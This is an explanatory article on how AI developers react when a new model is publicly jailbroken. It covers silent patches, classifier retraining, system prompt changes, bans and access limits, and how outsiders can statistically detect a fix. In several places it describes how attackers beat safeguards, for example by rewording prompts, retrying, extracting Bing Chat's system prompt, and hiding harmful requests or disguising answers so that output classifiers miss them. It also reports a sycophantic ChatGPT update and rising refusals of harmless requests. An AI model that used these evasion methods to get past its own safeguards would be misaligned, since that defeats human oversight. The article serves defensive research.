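# How AI developers respond when a newly launched model is publicly jailbroken

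## What can a developer change after a new model is publicly jailbroken?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to decline requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. Since at least 2023 people have looked for ways around those limits, and they often find one within hours or days of a new model's launch. The developer may then change the model or the systems around it, act against the people involved, argue that its safeguards haven't really failed, or do nothing.

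About four hours after OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a pseudonymous X user, Pliny the Prompter, posted a prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT to bypass the new model's restrictions. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the prompt worked until OpenAI patched it. Pliny told the site that no developer had ever fully patched any of Pliny's jailbreaks, and that when people reported that one had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would get it working again. Both accounts could be accurate, because a developer can block the exact wording of a prompt without blocking the technique behind it.

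A jailbreak like that one goes viral mostly because someone posts it publicly soon after launch and readers can reproduce it, or believe they can. Readers often have only that belief to go on, because a screenshot shows that a model produced some text once, but not that the text is correct or dangerous, or that the model would produce it again. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that one researcher's widely read post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because the researcher had only coaxed the model past its conversational refusals. Publicity does change the risk, though. In a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic gives the maximum score for "discoverability" to any technique that is already public, so a post can raise a jailbreak's rating even if the underlying flaw is months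 old.

### The layers of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot consists of a model and several systems around it. The developer can change each of these separately, and some changes take much longer than others.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. After a jailbreak, the developer can produce many similar prompts and train the model to refuse them, but this is slow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year, each with new training and evaluation. A developer can presumably complete a narrower safety fix faster, but it is more likely to take weeks than days.

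The gains can be large. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, gives Astra's refusal rate on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks as 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, which favors the newer one, although half the prompts came from an attacking model whose output was not used in the training. The drawback is that ordinary users get more unnecessary refusals. On OpenAI's test of harmless biology requests, the share wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

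A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places in front of a conversation, without any training. In the flattery episode, OpenAI pushed out a new system prompt late on the Sunday night, two days after finishing the rollout. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. The episode was not a jailbreak, but it is a rare dated record of how quickly a developer can make these two changes. For a brand-new model, restoring the previous version means going back to a weaker product. However, a system prompt edit affects harmless conversations too, and the model may apply the new line where it does not belong. There is little reason to expect an edit to stop a jailbreak that already gets the model to ignore its instructions. Outsiders can sometimes see such an edit. Fortune (2025) reported that Pliny, by then using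 the name Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the flattery fix and compared the two.

Safety classifiers are separate automated systems that monitor inputs, outputs or the model's internal activity and block harmful exchanges. The simplest way to adjust them is to change the threshold for blocking. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the "safety margin". Widening the margin blocks more attacks but also causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

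The developer can also retrain the classifier on examples of the new technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one such update, which the company trained between 12 and 30 June 2026, while the model was offline after a US government order. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work. Developers can respond more quickly with a classifier that reads a written policy each time it judges an exchange, because staff can rewrite the policy instead of retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this kind, Safety Reasoner. It needs a lot of compute, and in some launches safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total.

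Some classifiers add little to computing costs and rarely refuse harmless queries. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, while the next version adds about 1% to costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. But Anthropic built those classifiers mainly against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary use. The low figures probably do not carry over to cybersecurity, which is harder because a defender checking code for flaws and an attacker looking for a way in may send the same request.

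Developers can monitor past conversations for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal. Once a jailbreak is public, staff can immediately search for copies of it, though by then the model has already given the harmful answers. This monitoring causes no extra refusals for users, but OpenAI sends accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer.

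Based on that review, a developer can take action against an account immediately. OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suspend it or ban it, though the company describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025. Those figures cover its enforcement in general and don't include a separate count of jailbreakers.

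Finally, a developer can change its access rules, which determine who gets which capabilities. Astra completed 2.4% of OpenAI's test tasks on writing proof-of-concept exploits (code that demonstrates a software flaw) with its standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. After a jailbreak, a developer can restrict more capabilities to vetted users as quickly as it can change the product's settings. People with legitimate work but no credentials then have to wait or go without. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and could interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

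### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Which of these layers is worth changing depends on how much the jailbreak unlocks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic adds a minor category for techniques that reach only into the safety margin, so the output they obtain was probably harmless anyway.

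Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why in the case of cyberattacks. An attacker needs dozens to hundreds of turns to get meaningful uplift, which is help beyond what other available tools already provide. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the attack becomes much harder. Suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps and a fresh jailbreak works nine times in ten at each step. The chance of completing all 50 without a failure is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about one in 200. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so this calculation overstates the difficulty, but each retry takes time and gives the monitoring systems another chance to flag the account.

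A jailbreak can also make the model worse at the task. Anthropic found that some techniques cut a model's score on a test of PhD-level science from 74% to as low as 32%. But developers can't depend on this as a defence. With the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model scored 83.0% on a cybersecurity benchmark when nothing blocked the attack, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

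The argument for tolerating narrow jailbreaks is weaker when a single answer can cause serious harm. Under Anthropic's draft scale, staff may raise a rating if one output is severe enough on its own, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, however narrow the technique that produced it.

Viral posts are often hard to place on this scale. VentureBeat gave explicit song lyrics and X-ray interpretation as examples of what the GPT-4o prompt unlocked. A template that works for any request of that sort may still fail on bioweapons, where a developer concentrates its classifiers, so such examples don't show whether it is universal.

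### The possible responses

| Response | Layer it acts on | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Silent patch: a change that stops or weakens a known jailbreak, made without announcement | Refusal training, system prompt or safety classifiers | The posted prompt starts to fail, with no notice to explain why |
| Classifier update | Safety classifiers | More blocked requests, some of them harmless; sometimes an announcement with figures |
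| Takedown (removal of a shared item, such as a custom chatbot, that carries a jailbreak) or account ban | Account enforcement and access rules | A dead link; bans show up in aggregate counts or when the banned user complains |
| Public statement | None | The developer's account of what the jailbreak did or did not achieve |
| Withdrawal or restricted access | Access rules | The model disappears, or some of its abilities require verification |
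| Payment or consultation | None directly; the findings feed into refusal training and classifiers | Programme terms and summaries in system cards; individual reports usually stay private |
| No action | None | The technique keeps working |

Developers combine these changes freely. A takedown, such as OpenAI's removal of GODMODE, a jailbroken custom version of ChatGPT, removes one shared copy, and the developer can also silently patch the underlying model. A public statement can accompany a fix or replace one. Outsiders have difficulty telling several of these changes apart because models vary their answers between attempts. A prompt that used to work may fail today because of a silent patch, an unannounced classifier update or chance.

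The table is also written for models that the developer runs on its own servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot change or recall existing copies. The developer can still issue a statement, pay for reports, or train a more resistant successor, but people can keep using the old version. Bans and classifier updates affect only the copies that the developer hosts. The developer can also publish a filter for others to use, but it cannot control how they use it. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open-weight safety classifier whose licence lets anyone modify it, and whoever deploys it decides whether and how to act on its results.

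### Two outcomes to keep apart

A response can succeed by stopping the posted technique from working, or by making the next jailbreak take more time, skill or money to find or give the attacker less. Developers report that a technique has stopped working far more readily, because they only have to run the old attack again to check. Checking whether the next jailbreak is harder requires people to keep attacking the system and record how long they needed.

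In OpenAI's testing of GPT-5.6, fixes blocked known jailbreaks, but there was little sign that they made new ones harder to find. Using a universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, the model initially solved 10.0% of the benchmark's tasks with all safeguards running, and none after further fixes. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was red-teaming the same safeguards, or attacking them to find weaknesses. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see live classifier verdicts, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

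The results for Astra, two months later, were better but still mixed. The previously reported cyber jailbreaks that OpenAI retested no longer produced working exploits on its benchmark, and four private red-teaming firms with privileged access found no jailbreak that met the company's severity criteria. But OpenAI also searched for new techniques itself and found more jailbreaks that elicited help with exploit development, which it began fixing too.

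## What is a silent patch, and how can outsiders detect one?

OpenAI published those retests itself. Developers can also fix a jailbreak without telling anyone, which leaves outsiders with only the model's answers as evidence. A silent patch may block the posted wording, rewrite the system prompt, retrain a safety classifier, replace the model with a retrained one, or restrict a product feature that the jailbreak needs.

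Outsiders had very little evidence of whether and when OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak of 13 May 2024. OpenAI presented the model at around 10:30 a.m. Pacific time, and Pliny posted the jailbreak prompt at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat reported that the jailbreak was later patched, but gave no date and quoted no statement from the company. Pliny could get prompts that had supposedly stopped working to succeed again with a few retries, so this prompt may have failed now and then from the start, without any patch.

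### Four quiet changes and how far they reach

The fastest fix is to block the posted text or a distinctive string inside it. Few ordinary users notice because they rarely type such strings, but the block fails as soon as someone rewrites the prompt. This may have happened with Bing Chat, a search chatbot that Microsoft opened to early testers on 7 February 2023. A day later, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got it to reveal its hidden system prompt. Ars Technica reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) that Liu's wording had stopped working by Friday 10 February. Liu guessed that Microsoft had made only a slight change to a content filter, and he got the system prompt out again with a different method. This was a leak, not strictly a jailbreak, but the order of events is unusually clear. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked text was genuine and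 called it part of "an evolving list of controls", but the statement that Ars Technica relayed did not explain why Liu's wording had failed.

A system prompt edit can cover more, because an instruction can describe a whole category of request, but the model may not follow it under pressure. Bing Chat's system prompt told it not to disclose its internal codename, and it disclosed the codename along with the rest of the prompt. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures, listed system prompt instructions and classifiers among the company's defences and reported that the company was changing the product daily during the preview. With changes that frequent, an outsider could hardly link a prompt that stopped working to a particular edit.

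Replacing the model's snapshot (a particular dated version) with one that has had more refusal training can have a still broader effect, because the model learns from many examples and may decline rewordings that nobody has listed. But the safety training of deployed models often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*.

Unlike the other three, restricting a feature doesn't depend on recognising the attack. A limit on conversation length stops every technique that needs a long conversation, whatever the wording, but not those that fit in one message. When VentureBeat asked which systems were hardest to jailbreak, Pliny named those that accept only limited input, such as voice, and those with filters that wipe the whole conversation. However, all users lose the restricted feature, including the great majority who never tried to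 misuse it.

### Bing Chat's conversation limits

Microsoft openly made a change of this last kind in February 2023. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone. On 17 February, in a second post with the same title, it announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

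Neither of Microsoft's posts mentions jailbreaks. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) connected the cap with a series of incidents in which researchers and journalists got the chatbot to become "emotional" or reveal internal information. The two explanations are compatible, since a shorter session gives the model less chance to become confused and a persistent user less time to manipulate it. Microsoft's posts don't give rates of unwanted answers before and after the cap, so the cap's effect on deliberate attacks is unknown.

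After users asked for longer chats, Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 chats a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft then quietly raised the turn limit again. In early March, users noticed that sessions ran to eight turns, and Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin confirmed the change on Twitter, as Neowin reported in *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*. Users caught this change easily because they could count the turns, but a change in how often a model refuses is much harder to detect.

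### What happened to old jailbreaks

Researchers can detect a silent patch more easily when the developer keeps old snapshots available, because they can test the same prompt on the old and new versions. In 2023 OpenAI offered programmers dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. For *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) combined the most popular prompt from a jailbreak-sharing website with 100 sensitive questions and labelled the answers by hand.

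| Share of 100 sensitive questions answered | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-4, without it | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, with the jailbreak | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, without it | 2% | 8% |

GPT-4's drop is far too large to be chance, but chance could easily explain GPT-3.5's four-point drop. Still, OpenAI probably didn't aim the GPT-4 update at this one prompt. The June version also answered less often when nobody was attacking it, and its response rate on a survey of political and social opinions fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. The jailbreak may have weakened mainly because the model had become more cautious in general.

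*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the opposite pattern in a later GPT-3.5 update. The researchers collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, chose 55 from the 11 major groups of similar prompts, and tried each with 390 forbidden questions, five times per question. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 snapshot, 67.1% on the June one and 10.3% on the November one. Without a jailbreak, all three snapshots answered about 41% of the same questions. The model had not become less willing to answer in general, so the November version was reacting to the jailbreak prompts themselves.

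Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 equals, inside the prompts that had stopped working. The November version refused those too, which led them to suspect an undisclosed safeguard. It probably blocked more than exact strings, because changing 1% of the words raised average success only to 26.9%, while the same change would have gotten most of the prompts past an exact-match filter. Its coverage was still limited. Changing 10% of the words raised the most effective prompt's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, and attackers typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original rate.

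Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days, though it may have stopped working on the live product sooner. The snapshots show only that most of the GPT-3.5 decline came between June and November.

*All in How You Ask for It* (2024) covers snapshots from the same three months. The success rate of hand-written jailbreaks fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3%, but when the researchers generated new prompts against each snapshot, the rate stayed above 80%. This is the most useful result in the group because it distinguishes blocking posted prompts from blocking the method of producing them. OpenAI's updates made existing prompts less effective but did not make it noticeably harder to produce new ones by this method.

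*JailbreakRadar* (2024) found a similar split by rerunning a set of attacks every two weeks in early 2024. Around 16 February, OpenAI pointed the name "GPT-3.5" at a newer snapshot, and all but one of the attacks became less effective. Hand-written prompts declined the most, while three methods that generate prompts automatically remained fairly effective. Results were more stable for GPT-4, whose snapshot did not change. Both models' results also shifted slightly while the version name stayed the same. The paper suggests that minor unannounced updates may be the cause, although random variation could also explain these shifts.

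*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) provides weaker evidence. It compares successive versions of one famous prompt and finds that older versions succeeded less often, while the newest worked in all 200 attempts. The paper attributes this to OpenAI having begun to ban the known patterns. That is plausible, but the newer versions may just have been better prompts.

More recent retests have had similar results. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, and success generally fell from older models to newer ones. Some small models resisted better than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions well enough to give a harmful answer. The study compares different models, so it is evidence about how well developers train successors, but it can't show whether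 a developer quietly patched any one model.

Jailbreak success rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a success. *All in How You Ask for It* reports a 51.3% success rate for hand-written jailbreaks on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, while Shen and colleagues measured 10.3% on the same version. The studies used different prompts and questions, and probably different standards for what counts as an answer. Huang and colleagues count only complete answers to the original question, and several methods scored well below their published rates under that rule. They also tested eight existing automated judges on 330 responses they had labelled by hand, and the judges' accuracy ranged from 29% to 81%. The judge from *JailbreakRadar* came last because it counted almost any cooperative reply as a success, although *JailbreakRadar* had reported 94.84% accuracy for it on a different set.

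Huang and colleagues' judge scored 97% on their own test, but when *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judges on two hand-labelled datasets, a competing judge, JADES, came first overall. A fall in an attack's success rate within one study that uses the same judge throughout is therefore much better evidence of a silent patch than a difference between two studies.

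### Why a single failed retry shows little

Most people who try to check a patch have no old snapshot to compare with, so they paste the posted prompt into the current product. The result may differ from one attempt to the next. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each of its prompts ten times. Most prompts scored the same every time, but nearly one in five ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

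Different users may also be using different systems. A developer can run an A/B test, in which some users get a new version while others keep the old one, or route some messages to a smaller model and others to a larger one. Updates can also roll out slowly. OpenAI took around 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o in 2025, so two people comparing results that day could have been using different models. OpenAI can also apply stricter blocking to an account it has flagged, so someone who has spent a week posting jailbreaks can't reliably tell whether they still work for everyone else.

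Suppose a prompt worked in 9 of 10 attempts before a certain date and in 3 of 10 after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if nothing had changed. Of the 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 attempts came before the date, 1,826 put at least 9 of the 12 successes there, and another 1,826 are at least as lopsided in the opposite direction. Together these are about 2% of the total (p ≈ 0.02), so it is reasonable to conclude that something changed.

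If the tester had retried only once after the date and the prompt had failed, the same test would give 2/11, or about 0.18, which is weak evidence. A prompt that still works nine times in ten will fail for about ten of every hundred people who try it once, and if those ten post about it, readers may well conclude that the developer has patched it. Just three retries, all of them failures, would lower the figure to about 0.014.

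The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that only the date differs, so the tester should keep the account, settings and wording the same. Even then it shows only that something changed. To narrow down what, testers can borrow from the studies above and try three other requests:

- the harmful question without the jailbreak, which shows whether the model has become more cautious in general;
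- a harmless question inside the jailbreak, which shows whether something is reacting to the prompt's wording;
- a reworded version of the jailbreak, which shows how far the fix extends.

It also helps to first measure the noise, meaning how much the same version's answers vary between runs. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June version's. Between the two versions, 27% changed, which is clearly more than noise. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends treating differences in success rates as descriptive unless researchers have repeated the complete run and reported how much the results vary.

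These tests don't show which part of the system the developer changed. A retrained model and a new filter can both refuse a harmless request, such as adding 1 and 1, when it appears inside a familiar jailbreak. Comparing the product with an old model snapshot doesn't identify the change either, because a consumer product such as ChatGPT has a system prompt and other controls that the snapshot may lack.

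### Is the secrecy worth it?

The argument for patching silently is that announcements help attackers. A developer that describes a blocked technique also confirms that it used to work, and people may start looking for variants. An attacker who doesn't know about the patch may waste time on a prompt that no longer works.

This advantage seems small once a jailbreak has gone viral, because the technique is already public and attackers can simply try it to see whether it still works. They need only one success, whereas a researcher who wants to show that a fix holds needs a long run of failed attempts.

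Secrecy about updates also causes problems for people who aren't attacking the model. Between March and June 2023, GPT-4's replies to sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing also fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the new version added formatting marks around the code. Chen and colleagues describe the timing and content of such updates as opaque and warn that a sudden change can break software built on the model. Those coding failures probably had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but programmers could not have ruled out a connection without release notes.

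One option between silence and full disclosure is for the developer to tell the person who reported the flaw that it has been fixed. *Bing Chat*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a flaw that could leak users' data, not a jailbreak. Microsoft told the blog's author on 15 June 2023 that it had put a fix in place. The author reran the old attacks, found that they failed, and figured out part of the fix.

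Developers could also publish the date of a fix and its measured effect while leaving out the technique, much as Anthropic did with its new classifier for Fable 5. If the jailbreak is already public, attackers would learn little from this that they couldn't learn by retrying it a few times. Researchers would be able to compare the model's behavior before and after the fix, and people whose harmless requests had started to fail would have a possible explanation.

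## How is a safety classifier updated after a break, and at what cost?

A developer can update a safety classifier, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, without changing the model it guards. But because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks, even a slightly stricter classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

### From report to repair

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI sums up its handling of reported jailbreaks as "reproduce, mitigate and retest". In more detail, the developer receives or detects a jailbreak, reproduces it, generates variants, retrains the classifier on them, tests the retrained classifier on harmless traffic, deploys it, and retries the original attack.

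Before launching GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI collected jailbreaks from four private red-teaming firms and an automated search. The firms started on 3 June, and the search used more than 700,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time. OpenAI addressed all the firms' findings before launch and planned to keep the search running afterwards. By September, OpenAI had a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for new findings.

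Reproducing a jailbreak shows how serious it is. OpenAI first checks whether a technique gets prohibited answers to several different requests. It then tries the technique on long cybersecurity tests, where the model must get through hundreds of steps without triggering a block. Reproduction can also reveal that the classifier is not at fault. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an apparent universal jailbreak reported to Anthropic. The classifier had flagged the harmful output, but a bug that retraining would not have fixed let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the flag.

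After retraining, the developer has to choose how readily the classifier should block content. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of blocking thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while false positives stayed under preset limits.

Rerunning an old attack reveals little about how a defence handles new ones, so OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers it had kept out of training. One test allows an attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if it stops all of them. This standard is demanding because a defence that stops 99% of attempts would stop all 100 out of 100 only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI ran this test on the model without its classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier.

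### Turning one example into a thousand

If a developer retrains on the posted prompt alone, the classifier may learn to recognise little else. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way to avoid this. They showed a language model one successful jailbreak and had it write imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per attack strategy. They then used the imitations and a set of harmless prompts to retrain a classifier that screens users' prompts.

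The test covered six published attack strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, the researchers prepared an altered version and left it out of training to simulate attackers who adapt. Retraining the classifier on one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold for the strategies used in training and more than 15-fold for the altered versions. At exactly those ratios, an attack that used to work 60% of the time would work about once in 400 tries, and its altered version once in 25. An attacker can easily make 25 tries, so the protection against altered versions is weak unless failed attempts have consequences, such as a flagged account.

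Much of the drop in attack success came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained on repeated copies of the original examples instead, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over seen and altered versions. With 1,000 imitation attempts per strategy, the success rate was about 1.3%. The quality of the model writing the imitations mattered less, although switching from the weakest model to the strongest still cut attack success by roughly 40%.

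Peng and colleagues compared four other quick fixes. In one, a language model wrote text-matching patterns, which worked well on the attacks used to write them but declined much more than the retrained classifier on altered versions. The retrained classifier also caused the smallest rise in refusals of harmless prompts, partly because the researchers reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate steady. They note that the classifier had probably never been trained on that collection of harmless prompts before, so some of the benefit may have come from learning what those prompts look like.

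These results are impressive for one example per strategy, but the researchers wrote the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker sees what the updated classifier blocks and adjusts, and Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the repair works could design attacks to evade it. The approach also depends on the developer being able to recognise a jailbroken answer after the model has given it, and on the harm done before the repair being tolerable. It therefore suits misuse that needs many exchanges much better than misuse that needs only one.

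### How often does a classifier need retraining?

Even a good classifier gets worse as attackers change their methods. Piet and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a classifier on the first month's data. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Regular retraining almost eliminated the decline. Each week the researchers had the detector label the new prompts, then retrained it on those labels. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the detector that was not retrained. Retraining on human labels worked no better. In the final month, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

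However, self-labelling depends on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, and allowed 0.3% false positives, weekly retraining caught 97.3% of jailbreaks. Retraining every two months caught 95.5%, the same as never retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, to save money, left it slightly worse than one that was never retrained.

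Self-labelling worked mainly because public jailbreaks changed slowly in 2023. The researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks in the data from just 76 templates on one website, sampling the templates according to users' votes. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. On two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attempts that had produced harmful answers.

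For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second tool, called active monitoring. It takes a prompt that has produced a harmful answer, swaps in other harmful requests, and checks whether the model answers those too. This caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so they suggest using it to alert analysts instead of retraining directly on its labels.

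With monthly retraining, a jailbreak that goes viral on launch day would keep working for weeks, though that schedule might keep up with slower change. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates both its model and its classifiers every 24 hours. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The developer gathers jailbreaks from its own classifiers, the internet and a bug bounty, and buys others on black markets.

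The argument for daily patching depends on how slowly a novice can use the answers. Clymer and colleagues suppose that an amateur attempting something dangerous benefits from at most three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. If the developer patches each jailbreak within a day, the attacker gets about three useful answers from each one, so someone who needs 60 answers would have to find 20 jailbreaks. Daily patching works this way only if each patch also stops close variants, and the altered attacks in Peng and colleagues' test suggest that some would get through.

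Under the same safety case, the developer also has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access if testing predicts that overall risk will exceed a set limit. In a simulation with example numbers, risk reached the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and leave open what to do about harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

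Daily retraining is an assumption in this argument, and Anthropic's best-documented updates took longer. Its June 2026 cyber classifier took up to 18 days, and its revision of Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks. OpenAI's round-the-clock programme lets staff start on a new finding at any hour, but that doesn't guarantee a fix within a day.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers so that staff could change what they block by editing a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons lists explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Anthropic then creates more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and has another model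 generate further attacks. After a break, staff can add a rule or an attack type and generate new training data without waiting to collect real examples.

The original system used two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier ran as the answer was generated and, after every token, estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. Because one high estimate was enough to stop an answer, training gradually shifted from grading the estimate at each token to grading the highest estimate so far.

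On a sample of red-teaming prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) attacking an early version to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six to that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms.

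But that early version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, which would make a chatbot nearly useless. The improved version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, was a different system, built to block only chemical-weapons content. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks instead of the thousands of hours of human red-teaming that the early version went through. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, compared with 14% for the model alone. When they applied the improved method to the original, broader set of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%.

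### A cheaper design after new breaks

Further red-teaming exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. Some attackers hid a harmful request among harmless-looking text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the question, which the output classifier did not receive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then evaluates the answer alongside it. This was harder to bypass but needed 50% more computing power.

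To reduce compute, developers can screen every exchange with a lightweight classifier and pass only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The first classifier can be wrong often because it does not refuse anything by itself.

In the final version, the cheap stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced while writing its answer. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate model needs about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

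final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining them helps because the probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe must judge an answer before it is complete, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple training method would teach the probe to flag those too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

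Red-teamers attacked four systems, and the researchers counted "high-risk" breaks, in which the model answered more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | High-risk breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
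| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because red-teamers found so few breaks and the researchers changed the questions and bounty terms between some rounds. If the final version were as easy to break as the original, red-teamers would find about 3.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts on average, and there would be about a 12% chance that they found one or none.

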